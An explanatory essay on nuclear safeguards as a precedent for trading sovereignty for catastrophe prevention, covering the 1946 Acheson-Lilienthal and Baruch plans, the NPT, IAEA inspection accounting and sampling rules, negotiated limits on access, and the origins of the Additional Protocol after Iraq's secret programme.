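# Nuclear inspections and sovereignty as a precedent for trading freedom for the prevention of catastrophe

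## What did states agree to when they accepted nuclear inspections?

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, surveillance and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA, founded in 1957, also promotes peaceful nuclear technology. Most of its inspections rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It allows five of them, the nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), to hold nuclear weapons. All the others, the non-nuclear-weapon states, have promised not to build a bomb and to let the IAEA check their nuclear industries.

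A state that accepts that check gives up part of its sovereignty, its recognised right to decide what happens on its territory without outside control. Foreign officials enter its plants, count its material and report to an international board. The arrangement also depends on legitimacy, meaning an institution's right, rather than its power, to make rules and be obeyed. The IAEA has no police or army, so it matters a good deal whether governments think it has that right. People who want to restrain other technologies often point to the agency as a precedent. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, did so before the US Senate in May 2023, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*.

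### Why the same plants serve reactors and bombs

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises that share to 3 to 5 per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for a bomb. Both levels are reached with the same kind of machine, and enriching natural uranium to reactor grade takes well over half of the work needed to reach bomb grade.

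Plutonium offers another route to a weapon. It forms inside any reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, which the owner can then put back into a reactor or into the core of a weapon. An inspector therefore learns little from looking at an enrichment or reprocessing plant itself. The inspector needs to know where the output goes, and the government's plans for it may change from one year to the next.

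*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, written by five American consultants (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), described peaceful and military nuclear work as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". It argued that if countries merely promise not to make bombs, their neighbours have only the promise to rely on, and they have reason to doubt it because a bomb is most useful as a surprise.

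### The larger offer of 1946

The United States then had the only atomic bombs in the world, but its government did not expect that to last. In November 1945 it had declared with Britain and Canada that no country could keep a monopoly on the weapon and that there was no adequate military defence against it. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee to decide what to propose to the United Nations. The committee gave this work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three executives of large companies. Their work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

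Barnard and colleagues set out to design an inspection system but unanimously rejected any scheme that relied on inspection alone. Some of their reasons were practical. Guarding a single diffusion plant (the main enrichment technology of the day) would take an estimated 300 inspectors. Able people would not want a job looking for bad faith, and inspectors who did no research of their own would soon be unable to recognise a new kind of factory. But the consultants saw national rivalry as the central problem. As long as each country ran its own dangerous plants, each would suspect the others, and that suspicion would give them a motive to start secret work.

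So the consultants proposed to take the dangerous plants away from countries. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, operate the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies would keep the activities the consultants classed as safe, under licence and light inspection. These were the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science, small research reactors, and power reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which nobody could turn into a bomb without a further large technical effort. They estimated that this would leave about half of all atomic power open to competition.

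The scheme is attractive because it simplifies the inspector's job. If states only promise peaceful use, an inspector who finds a uranium mine must work out what the ore is for. Under the Authority's monopoly, any mine run by someone else is a violation, so inspectors can raise the alarm years before there is a bomb. The consultants also wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles across countries so that none would gain too much by seizing the ones on its soil.

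Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept most of it but added penalties, which the consultants had deliberately not addressed. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists offences that include illegally holding a bomb or bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants and wilfully obstructing its work. He suggested that individuals could be tried for such crimes, as at Nuremberg. He also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto punishment. He argued that a country might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, which left no time for debate. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that the chamber received the speech warmly but that delegates in the corridors called the veto clause "unrealistic".

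### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first and setting up international control later. Baruch had proposed starting with control, with the United States giving up its bombs only once control worked. Gromyko's draft treaty, as summarised in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, banned the production and use of atomic weapons at once. States would destroy their stocks within three months and pass their own laws against violators within six.

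Gromyko made three main objections to the American plan, in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) and in the newspapers. He said it aimed to give one country a monopoly, put off the ban on bombs indefinitely, and invaded sovereignty. On sovereignty, Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* reports him saying that unlimited control would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs.

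The plan was meant to end the American monopoly eventually, but the charge of monopoly is fairly accurate about the transition. According to the excerpt in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants accepted that the United States would lose nearly everything that gave it its lead once the plan was in full operation. That would take years, however, and the committee that forwarded the report to the secretary of state pointed out that nothing in it set a date for the United States to stop making bombs. The Soviet Union was to open its territory and its uranium to an international body while the United States stayed armed. It also had reason to think that such a body would lean towards Washington, as most members of the UN General Assembly did. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the veto was Moscow's only protection against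 being outvoted there.

Better terms probably would not have helped. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference or control. Moscow did soften late in 1946. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's own papers, shows him approving a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet veto applied. He did so partly because Americans were using the Soviet silence about control to their political advantage. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not either. Gromyko was a participant speaking in hindsight, but his account fits both the crash programme and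 the American record. Washington worried about Soviet troops in Europe and considered no concession on the overall plan.

In late December 1946 the commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union was set to veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

### The smaller bargain

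The system that followed required far less of states. President Eisenhower proposed an international agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953, and the IAEA's Statute, its founding charter, took effect in 1957. Under the Statute, the agency helps countries use nuclear technology and applies safeguards to the projects it assists and to others where governments request them. If inspectors find a breach, the agency's Board of Governors reports it to the UN Security Council. The agency does not own the world's uranium or its enrichment plants.

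In Röhrlich's reading, the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded from mixed motives. Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology, slow the spread of weapons, make nuclear development respectable despite its risks, and secure American leadership in the field. More generally, she finds that the system grew out of what states were willing to accept, which was seldom the strictest option available.

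The NPT turned this voluntary checking into a duty for most of its members. Its terms are short enough to set out from UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text as the UN's disarmament office publishes it:

- Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to hand over nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them.
- Article II forbids the non-nuclear-weapon states to receive, make or otherwise acquire them.
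- Article III obliges the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It also bars every party from exporting such material, or the equipment for producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply there.
- Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of technology.
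- Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.
- Article X lets any party leave on three months' notice, "in exercising its national sovereignty", if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The unequal terms this produced were controversial from the start, and the relative weight of the treaty's articles is also disputed. Diplomats usually describe three equal pillars: non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use. Lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) argue that the text reflects two different fears, that nuclear weapons would spread and that the superpowers would race to build more of them, and that readers have to decide which fear should guide their interpretation.

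Compared with the 1946 offer, the NPT leaves nearly everything in national hands. A state keeps its mines, reactors and enrichment plants, and can withdraw from the treaty without giving them up. Cases of cheating go to the Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states hold the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. This is close to the arrangement that Barnard and colleagues thought hopeless, in which states control dangerous plants and inspectors check them. The treaty does have two features they would have recognised, an agency that helps states as well as policing them, and a condition on exports. Its record since 1970 is the test of whether their pessimism was justified.

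### The general form of the trade

Behind both offers is an argument that has nothing to do with uranium in particular. An actor gives up a defined freedom. Others give up the same freedom. The risk of a catastrophe that would hurt all of them falls, by an amount worth more to each than the freedom was. If p is the probability of catastrophe without the agreement, q the probability with it, L the loss, and F the value of the freedom plus the nuisance of being checked, then the actor should accept when

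(p − q) × L > F.

In a hypothetical case, a government thinks that a nuclear war in its region has a 5 per cent chance over thirty years if its neighbours are free to arm, and a 2 per cent chance if everyone renounces the bomb. Joining is then worth 3 per cent of the loss such a war would cause, which is an enormous amount. This makes the argument persuasive, but it needs scrutiny because it can justify almost any restriction if the possible loss is large enough, and nobody can directly measure how much the restriction lowers the chance of war.

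The trade succeeds only if, among other conditions, the danger is real. After Hiroshima, few people doubted that nuclear weapons could destroy cities. But Röhrlich warns that it is too simple to say the shock convinced leaders they had to stop the weapons from spreading. Several prominent figures thought nobody could stop the spread, and the first international nuclear authority was not established until more than a decade after the bombing.

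Monitoring also has to work. According to the 1946 consultants, its danger signals must be unambiguous and come early enough for other states to act.

Reciprocity matters most in the inequality. A state rarely fears its own bomb, so its gain from the agreement is its neighbours' restraint. If no other state matches its renunciation, p stays about where it was. In 1946, Moscow and Washington each wanted the other to move first. The NPT only partly solves this problem, since the non-nuclear-weapon states match one another's renunciation while the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate disarmament.

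Finally, somebody has to respond to cheating, because detection without a response only gives the victims advance warning. Baruch called punishment the "very heart" of the matter.

### Whose freedom?

"Freedom" in this argument covers three things. A state's freedom is its sovereignty over nuclear policy and over who enters its territory. A company's freedom is its ability to keep secrets, such as the design of a centrifuge or how a process is run. A person's freedom is the liberty to work, travel, speak and publish without surveillance or questioning.

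Barnard and his fellow consultants wrote that inspection would persistently challenge the good faith of nations and open industrial secrets to "prying". Inspectors would question individuals whatever their rank, and would have to keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

A government that accepts inspectors gives up some of its own autonomy, but it may also give up a firm's secrets and an engineer's privacy, even though neither the firm nor the engineer took part in the negotiation. Article III of the NPT gives companies some protection by requiring safeguards to avoid hampering economic or technological development. The treaty has no similar article for individuals.

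The inequality also represents the bargain as a single decision, but states have had to keep it for more than half a century. Three standards suit such a bargain. Durability is whether the arrangement keeps its members and continues its inspections over decades, through crises and changes of government. Legitimacy here means whether those under inspection accept the IAEA's right to make demands of them, even when they dislike the demands. Resistance is anything states, companies or individuals do to refuse, delay, narrow or evade the checks, from haggling over a clause to expelling the inspectors.

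## How do routine inspections work, and what limits did states put on them?

Governments did much of their bargaining over nuclear inspections before the inspections began. The NPT left the details of safeguards to agreements that each non-nuclear-weapon state would sign with the IAEA. In 1970 the agency's Board of Governors set up a committee, open to all member states, to write a common model for these agreements. The committee produced the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153 from its number in the agency's series of circulars. The Board passed resolutions on its use in July 1970 and February 1971, and the text came out in May 1971, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency Guidelines for Safeguards Agreements under Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1971). Agreements based on this model are called comprehensive safeguards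 agreements.

Countries with large nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons bargained hardest. In 1967, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community had already objected to a treaty that required inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, according to the US State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. They were worried partly about commercial disadvantage, because foreign inspectors would enter a German or Japanese fuel company's plant but not its American competitor's. The United States eventually signed an agreement that let the IAEA apply safeguards there too, but it did not take effect until 1980.

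The committee's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, covers almost everything a state does with nuclear material but lets inspectors see rather little of it. The IAEA's earlier agreements had applied to specified facilities or materials, such as one imported reactor. INFCIRC/153 applies to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, wherever they are. The committee rejected one government's proposal to limit inspection to material that the state itself had reported, and put the restrictions in the rules on access instead.

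### From the first declaration to the yearly conclusion

When a new agreement takes effect, the government has until 30 days after the end of that month to send the IAEA an initial report of all the nuclear material it must put under safeguards. Inspectors then make "ad hoc" inspections to check the report, and they may go anywhere that the report or an earlier visit indicates there is material. Mines and ore-processing plants are exempt, although the consultants of 1946 had wanted mines in international hands. Full accounting begins once the uranium is pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel.

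The government also gives the IAEA design information for each plant, covering its capacity, its layout, the route that material takes through it and the operator's measurement methods. The IAEA uses this to divide the plant into material balance areas, zones where everything that enters and leaves can be measured, and to pick strategic points, where measurements, seals and cameras will together give it enough information. The standard deadline for submitting the design was once normally 180 days before nuclear material arrived, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), and by then a plant might be nearly complete. Under the modified rule, the government is to submit the design as soon as it decides to build.

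After that, the state does the daily work. Operators weigh and sample each batch and keep the records for at least five years. The national authority reports changes in stock within 30 days of the end of each month. At intervals the operator takes a physical inventory, counting or measuring everything on hand, and the authority sends the IAEA a balance. Much like an auditor, the agency relies on the state's books but must also make independent measurements.

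Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last inspection. If no one has, the inspector can usually accept the earlier measurement of the contents. A camera above a pool of used reactor fuel would record a crane lifting out a heavy cask. INFCIRC/153 treats accounting as the fundamental measure and seals and cameras as "complementary" ones.

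*The work of nuclear safeguards inspectors*, published by the Spanish nuclear industry association Foro Nuclear, describes a visit to a power station. The inspectors check the monitoring systems, the seals and the fuel pool, and collect samples. The samples are sent without the plant's name to the IAEA's laboratory in Austria and to other laboratories. The inspectors go over their work with the plant's staff and show them the report that will go to headquarters. The visit may take a day or more. Elsewhere, inspectors also compare the operator's records with the government's reports and measure a selection of items.

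Inspectors have to consider misuse of the plant as well as theft from it, and NTI's *Treaty Verification* (2025) includes both in its definition of safeguards. An enrichment plant could make bomb-grade uranium from material it never recorded. To detect this, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send the dust for analysis. Georgia Tech explains that a particle smaller than a speck of dust is enough to identify the level of enrichment, though the result takes days or weeks. Instruments at some plants also measure enrichment continuously.

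Once a year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state. For 2022, the IAEA's *Nuclear Verification* lists 74 states where the agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities, and 106 where it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. The other eight accept checks only on selected plants or items. Checking declared material does not show that a state has no undeclared material, so the stronger conclusion requires the wider access that came with the Additional Protocol in 1997.

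### How much material, and how soon?

The stated objective in INFCIRC/153 is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence through the risk of being caught. The text gives no number for "timely" or "significant", but the IAEA later set numbers for both as working targets.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of metal at 90 per cent enrichment. The timeliness goal is how quickly inspectors aim to detect that such an amount is missing.

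| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The deadlines roughly follow how much work remains to make a weapon. A state with plutonium metal might shape it into a weapon component in about a week. Used fuel needs chemical separation first, and low-enriched uranium needs more enrichment.

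Both sets of numbers are open to criticism. The Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a competent designer today could use less. The 8 kg figure includes an allowance for manufacturing losses, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but the figure is best read as a round number. The one-year goal for low-enriched uranium also seems too long, since a state with a large centrifuge plant could enrich reactor-grade uranium to weapons grade in weeks or months. That is one reason inspectors visit enrichment plants far more often than once a year.

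The IAEA describes its timeliness goals as performance targets that set how often and how intensively it checks. They apply to the inspectors, and the model agreement sets no such deadlines for the state. When inspectors miss a goal, the agency loses assurance, but this does not show that a state has cheated.

### When the books do not balance

The central calculation is simple bookkeeping:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

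Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,970 kg and finds 110 kg at the final stocktaking. The material unaccounted for is 100 + 8,000 − 7,970 − 110 = 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities. This difference may be only measurement error, because none of the four numbers is exact.

Inspectors can easily account for the fuel at a power reactor because it arrives and leaves in sealed assemblies with serial numbers, which they can count. Accounting is harder at a reprocessing plant, where plutonium travels dissolved in acid through tanks and pipes. Some of it sticks to the equipment and some leaves with the waste. Staff can only estimate the total from volumes and samples.

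Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the error in the plutonium balance of a plant that size were 1 per cent of throughput, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A discrepancy of 20 kg would be well within that uncertainty.

The smallest theft that a yearly balance can reliably detect is larger still. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation and the inspectors want a false alarm in no more than one in every twenty years when nothing is stolen, they must ignore discrepancies below about 1.65 × 80 = 132 kg. A theft would have to be about twice that size, some 263 kg, to have a 95 per cent chance of setting off the alarm. That is enough plutonium for more than thirty bombs. The IAEA could set a lower threshold, but it would then accuse innocent governments every few years, and they would stop taking its accusations seriously.

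More frequent balances help inspectors detect theft. If the plant draws up a balance every month, each one covers about 667 kg and the 1 per cent error falls to under 7 kg, which is less than one significant quantity. By the same reasoning as before, inspectors could then reliably catch an abrupt theft of about 22 kg within weeks. But emptying and measuring the plant every month would severely disrupt production, so in practice the operator has to estimate the plutonium inside the equipment while it runs, which adds error. A thief could also take just 2 kg a month. Adding up twelve monthly balances would expose him only if the errors were random and partly cancelled out, in which case the yearly uncertainty would be about 23 kg. If the scales were off by 1 per cent in the same direction every time, the errors would add up to 80 kg again.

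Cameras don't measure plutonium, so they can't reduce the 80 kg uncertainty, but they make it harder to exploit. Someone using the uncertainty as cover still has to get plutonium out of a heavily shielded building with a limited number of doors, pipes and cranes. If inspectors have cameras, seals and radiation detectors on all of them, that person must also defeat the equipment. This argument is sound, but it offers a different kind of assurance, because footage showing no removal can't be used to lower the uncertainty in the plutonium accounts. The assurance also depends on inspectors having considered every exit and on the government leaving the cameras running.

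### How many items do inspectors check?

Much nuclear material sits in cans, drums or fuel assemblies, and an inspector rarely has time to measure each one. INFCIRC/153 tells the agency to use random sampling, for which inspectors have a standard rule:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items in the store, d is the number a cheat would have to falsify, β is the inspectors' accepted chance of missing the fraud, and n is the number of items they must check.

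If inspectors check n of N items at random, each item has a probability of 1 − n/N of going unchecked. The probability that all d falsified items go unchecked is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the rule.

If a store has 100 cans, each supposed to contain 0.8 kg of plutonium, an operator who wants to steal a significant quantity has to empty 10 of them and fill them with something else. With N = 100, d = 10 and β = 0.1, the rule gives 100 × (1 − 0.794) = 20.6, so inspectors check 21 cans and have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. The rule slightly overstates the number needed, because an exact calculation, which accounts for inspectors never drawing the same can twice, shows that 20 would be enough.

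Sampling works well here, since inspectors can check a fifth of the store and catch nine thefts in ten. They have to check more cans when each one holds more. If the cans held 4 kg each, the thief would need only two, and inspectors would have to check 69 for the same chance of catching him. At 8 kg he would need one, and they would have to check 90.

A thief who took a little from every can would be harder to catch. A quick radiation reading reveals a can full of sand but would miss one that is 5 per cent short. Inspectors therefore use several methods on the same store, checking many items with fast, crude instruments and a few by careful weighing or laboratory analysis. They still cannot reliably detect thefts smaller than the error of the best method, which is the same problem they face at a reprocessing plant.

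### The limits that states wrote in

The most consequential restriction is on where inspectors may go. On routine inspections, INFCIRC/153 gives them access "only to the strategic points" and to the accounting records. Each state negotiates the list of points with the agency in a separate document, the Subsidiary Arrangements. Inspectors have no routine right to look inside other buildings, even one across the road. This is quite reasonable for tracking declared material, because the points are chosen so that nobody can move it without passing one. But it is close to useless for finding undeclared material, as became clear in 1991, when Iraq was found to have hidden a weapons programme.

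A government can also refuse individual inspectors. The director general proposes each one by name, with nationality, qualifications and grade, and the government has 30 days to answer. It can also withdraw its acceptance later. The model agreement doesn't require the government to give a reason, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the director general can take the matter to the Board. A country can use this veto to keep out an inspector it suspects of spying for a rival, but it can also use it to remove one who is too effective.

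Companies won protections for their secrets in the negotiations. The agency must take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a design is especially sensitive, inspectors read the documents on the state's premises and leave them there. The state can also ask for a separate material balance area around a secret process, so that inspectors measure the material entering and leaving the area without looking inside.

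Treating a plant as a box works for bookkeeping, because material that goes in must either come out or still be there. It works less well for detecting what happens inside, where an operator could rearrange centrifuges to produce bomb-grade uranium. Countries with centrifuge plants accepted this in 1983 and agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls at short notice, a limited number of times a year.

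The amount of inspection has a ceiling too. A plant with no more than five effective kilograms of material gets at most one routine inspection a year. (For plutonium an effective kilogram is simply a kilogram. For enriched uranium it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 1,000 kg of 4 per cent uranium counts as 1.6.) The ceiling for a reactor works out at 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the annual maximum is

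30 × √E inspector-days,

where E is the stock or the yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is larger. No such plant has a ceiling below 450 days. For the reprocessing plant with 8,000 kg, the formula gives about 2,680 inspector-days, or nine people working full time. The square root is good for large plants: one that handles four times as much plutonium faces only twice as much inspection, although its measurement error in kilograms is four times as large.

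Most of the remaining limits concern advance notice and the conduct of inspections. The agency gives at least 24 hours' notice for plants with the most dangerous material and a week for others, and names the inspectors who are coming. It may make some routine inspections without notice, but whenever practicable it has to tell the state in advance roughly when to expect them. State officials may accompany inspectors as long as the officials cause no delay. Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to staff.

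A state can even take material out of safeguards. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy, so a state may, for example, withdraw uranium to fuel a submarine. It must declare that it will not use the material in a weapon and agree with the agency on when safeguards will resume. Until then, the agency gets no classified information about how the military uses the material. Inspectors would therefore be unable to see weapons-usable fuel for years at a time, even if the state followed the rules.

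States with little or no nuclear material got much lighter terms. About 100 of them have a small quantities protocol, whose original text suspends most of the safeguards agreement, including the initial report and the agency's right to inspect. The Board decided in 2005 that this was too lax and revised the standard text, but it could not impose the new version on states that had signed the old one. In 2023, according to the IAEA, 79 states had the revised protocol and 21 still had the original. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about states with the original protocol, and the EU, in a statement to the Board on the safeguards report for 2025, urged them to update or give up their protocols.

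These limits made the deal weak on undeclared material, but stricter terms may have meant fewer members. West Germany and Italy ratified the NPT in 1975 and Japan in 1976, after they had seen what inspection would involve. These countries were among the most able to build a bomb, and they had objected openly to the inspections. No one knows whether they would have accepted inspectors who could go anywhere in their factories.

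### Special inspections

The negotiators left the IAEA one way around these limits. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency may request a special inspection if it decides that its information from a state, including the results of routine inspections, "is not adequate" for it to do its job. A special inspection may exceed the ceiling on effort or go beyond the strategic points, including to places the state never declared.

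The agency and the state begin by consulting at once. Any extra access needs the state's agreement, and inspectors may not force their way in at any stage. If the state refuses, the Board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on it to comply without delay, even if the state has started a formal dispute. If the state still does not comply, the Board can find that the agency is unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons, and report the case to the UN Security Council. The state cannot take that finding to arbitration.

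Analysts usually count two special inspection cases since 1971. Romania's new government invited the agency in 1992, after disclosing that the previous regime had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium, and North Korea refused a request in 1993. The agency did not request a special inspection in Syria, although Syria kept inspectors away from three sites that the agency linked to a building Israel had bombed in 2007. The Board still found Syria in non-compliance in 2011.

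Part of the explanation is practical, since the agency has to know where to look, and before 1991 it made little use of satellite images or intelligence from member states. The political obstacle is greater. By making a request, the agency publicly signals that it suspects a government of hiding something, and if the government refuses, the Board must either escalate or visibly back down. Directors general have generally preferred to negotiate a voluntary visit, and since 1997 they have also been able to use short-notice visits under the Additional Protocol in states that accept it.

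The right to demand a special inspection may still do some good when it isn't used, since some governments probably agree to a quiet visit to avoid a formal demand. But Syria had good reason to fear such a demand, and it kept the sites closed for years without receiving one. Each decade without a special inspection also makes the next request look more like a finding of guilt, which gives a director general another reason not to make it.

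### Scale and cost

The IAEA reported that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by June 2025, and that in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verifications in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications, used nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

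The IAEA regularly sends about 275 of the roughly 870 staff in its safeguards department into the field as inspectors. That is fewer than the consultants of 1946 wanted for one enrichment plant. In 2023 the inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field, or about 52 days each. Inspecting one reprocessing plant of the size in the example up to its ceiling would take nearly a fifth of that total.

They watch over an enormous amount of material by comparison. At the end of 2022 the IAEA had 230,754 significant quantities under safeguards. Most of this is plutonium in used fuel, which is heavy, intensely radioactive and hard to steal. Even so, one part in ten thousand of the total would be enough for 23 bombs.

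The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. Nuclear verification is the largest programme, receiving €171.4 million, or 39 per cent of operating funds. That averages about €130,000 for each of some 1,300 locations. It covers only the agency's costs, and governments and operators mostly pay their own costs for record-keeping, escorts and interruptions.

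The secretariat had asked for a budget increase to match inflation, but member states held the budget at its 2025 level in cash terms, even though the amount of material under safeguards keeps growing. Some of them also pay late. nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), a reposted commentary, reports that the United States and China together account for 45 per cent of the annual budget and that both have increasingly failed to pay on time. In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the director general, warned the Board that without significant payments soon the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations.

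## What did the Additional Protocol add after Iraq's secret programme was found?

Iraq belonged to the NPT, had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and through the 1980s let IAEA inspectors visit on schedule. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up nuclear weapons work, and IAEA teams with much wider powers than ordinary inspectors uncovered a large secret effort to build a bomb. The annual inspections of declared plants had left this effort virtually undetected, according to *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, a memorandum for the US Congress (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017).

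The largest part of the programme enriched uranium with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then dropped as too expensive. Few people outside Iraq had thought to look for it. Iraq had made only small amounts of low-enriched uranium this way, but it was building full-size plants. Its scientists had also worked on centrifuges and separated a few grams of plutonium.

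Much of the research took place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad that inspectors already visited. In *Transcript of Interview with Laura Rockwood* (2006), from the American national laboratory PNNL, Rockwood, the IAEA lawyer who drafted the Additional Protocol, recalled that inspectors went to a couple of reactors and, she thought, a fuel laboratory. Elsewhere on the site, Iraq was doing work that could support a weapons programme. The inspectors had no information about those buildings, and their routine access was limited to agreed strategic points.

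The IAEA made this worse by allocating inspection time largely according to quantities of nuclear material, so most of it went to countries with big civilian nuclear industries, such as Japan, West Germany and Canada. Iraq's most sensitive declared material was fuel for research reactors, which inspectors checked about twice a year. Their accounts of that fuel were correct, but some of it was highly enriched. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began preparing to extract the uranium for a bomb between visits. The war ended that plan, but without it inspectors might have detected the diversion too late.

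### Powers the IAEA already had

The IAEA secretariat began reviewing the whole system in 1991. Late in 1993 the review became Programme 93+2, which was meant to produce results within two years. Rich Hooper, who led it, sorted the proposals by whether the agency could act on them under existing agreements or needed each state's new consent.

Part 1 consisted of the measures that needed no new consent, including earlier design information, satellite images and environmental sampling, according to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*. The Board let the staff go ahead with them in 1995. Environmental sampling means wiping surfaces for revealing dust, and inspectors needed no new treaty to do this in rooms they were already entitled to enter. Such traces had already proved useful in Iraq's case. American analysts reportedly identified Iraq's electromagnets partly from particles on the clothes of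 foreign hostages held at Tuwaitha.

Part 2 was harder, because it concerned factories, laboratories and buildings that the existing agreements did not cover. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), a history compiled for the US Department of Energy, records that in 1992 the staff proposed that states voluntarily report exports, imports and production of nuclear goods. By 1995 the staff were telling the Board that they needed something more stable, since a state can withdraw voluntary permission at any time.

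Rockwood and her colleagues considered rewriting INFCIRC/153, but reopening it might have let governments weaken it. They chose a protocol that a state signs in addition to its existing agreement. A committee of member states negotiated the text, known as INFCIRC/540, from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board approved it unchanged on 15 May 1997. Signing is voluntary, but a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must accept the whole protocol if it signs.

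### What states must declare

INFCIRC/153 asks a state about its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Article 2 of the protocol asks about the industry around them. The state must describe:

- government research on the fuel cycle, even where it uses no nuclear material;
- the use and contents of each building on a nuclear site;
- the scale of work at factories making specialised equipment, such as the spinning tubes inside centrifuges;
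- the location, status and capacity of uranium mines and mills;
- stocks of and trade in uranium that is not yet pure enough for full accounting;
- exports of specialised nuclear equipment, and imports if the agency asks;
- government-approved plans for the next ten years.

The list of buildings is a direct response to Tuwaitha. The rest of the declaration gives the agency figures to compare. Suppose a country's mines produce 100 tonnes of uranium in a year, but its stocks and exports account for only 60. The missing 40 tonnes contain about 284 kg of uranium-235. An enrichment plant that left 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste could turn them into about 180 kg of bomb-grade uranium, or more than six significant quantities. The gap may be due to poor record-keeping at the mine, but without the declaration the agency would not know about it.

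### Where inspectors may go

The protocol calls its visits "complementary access". Rockwood says the drafters deliberately avoided the word "inspection". They wanted a way to settle questions at a technical level, without the political drama of demanding a special inspection. Under Articles 4 and 5, the conditions for access vary by location.

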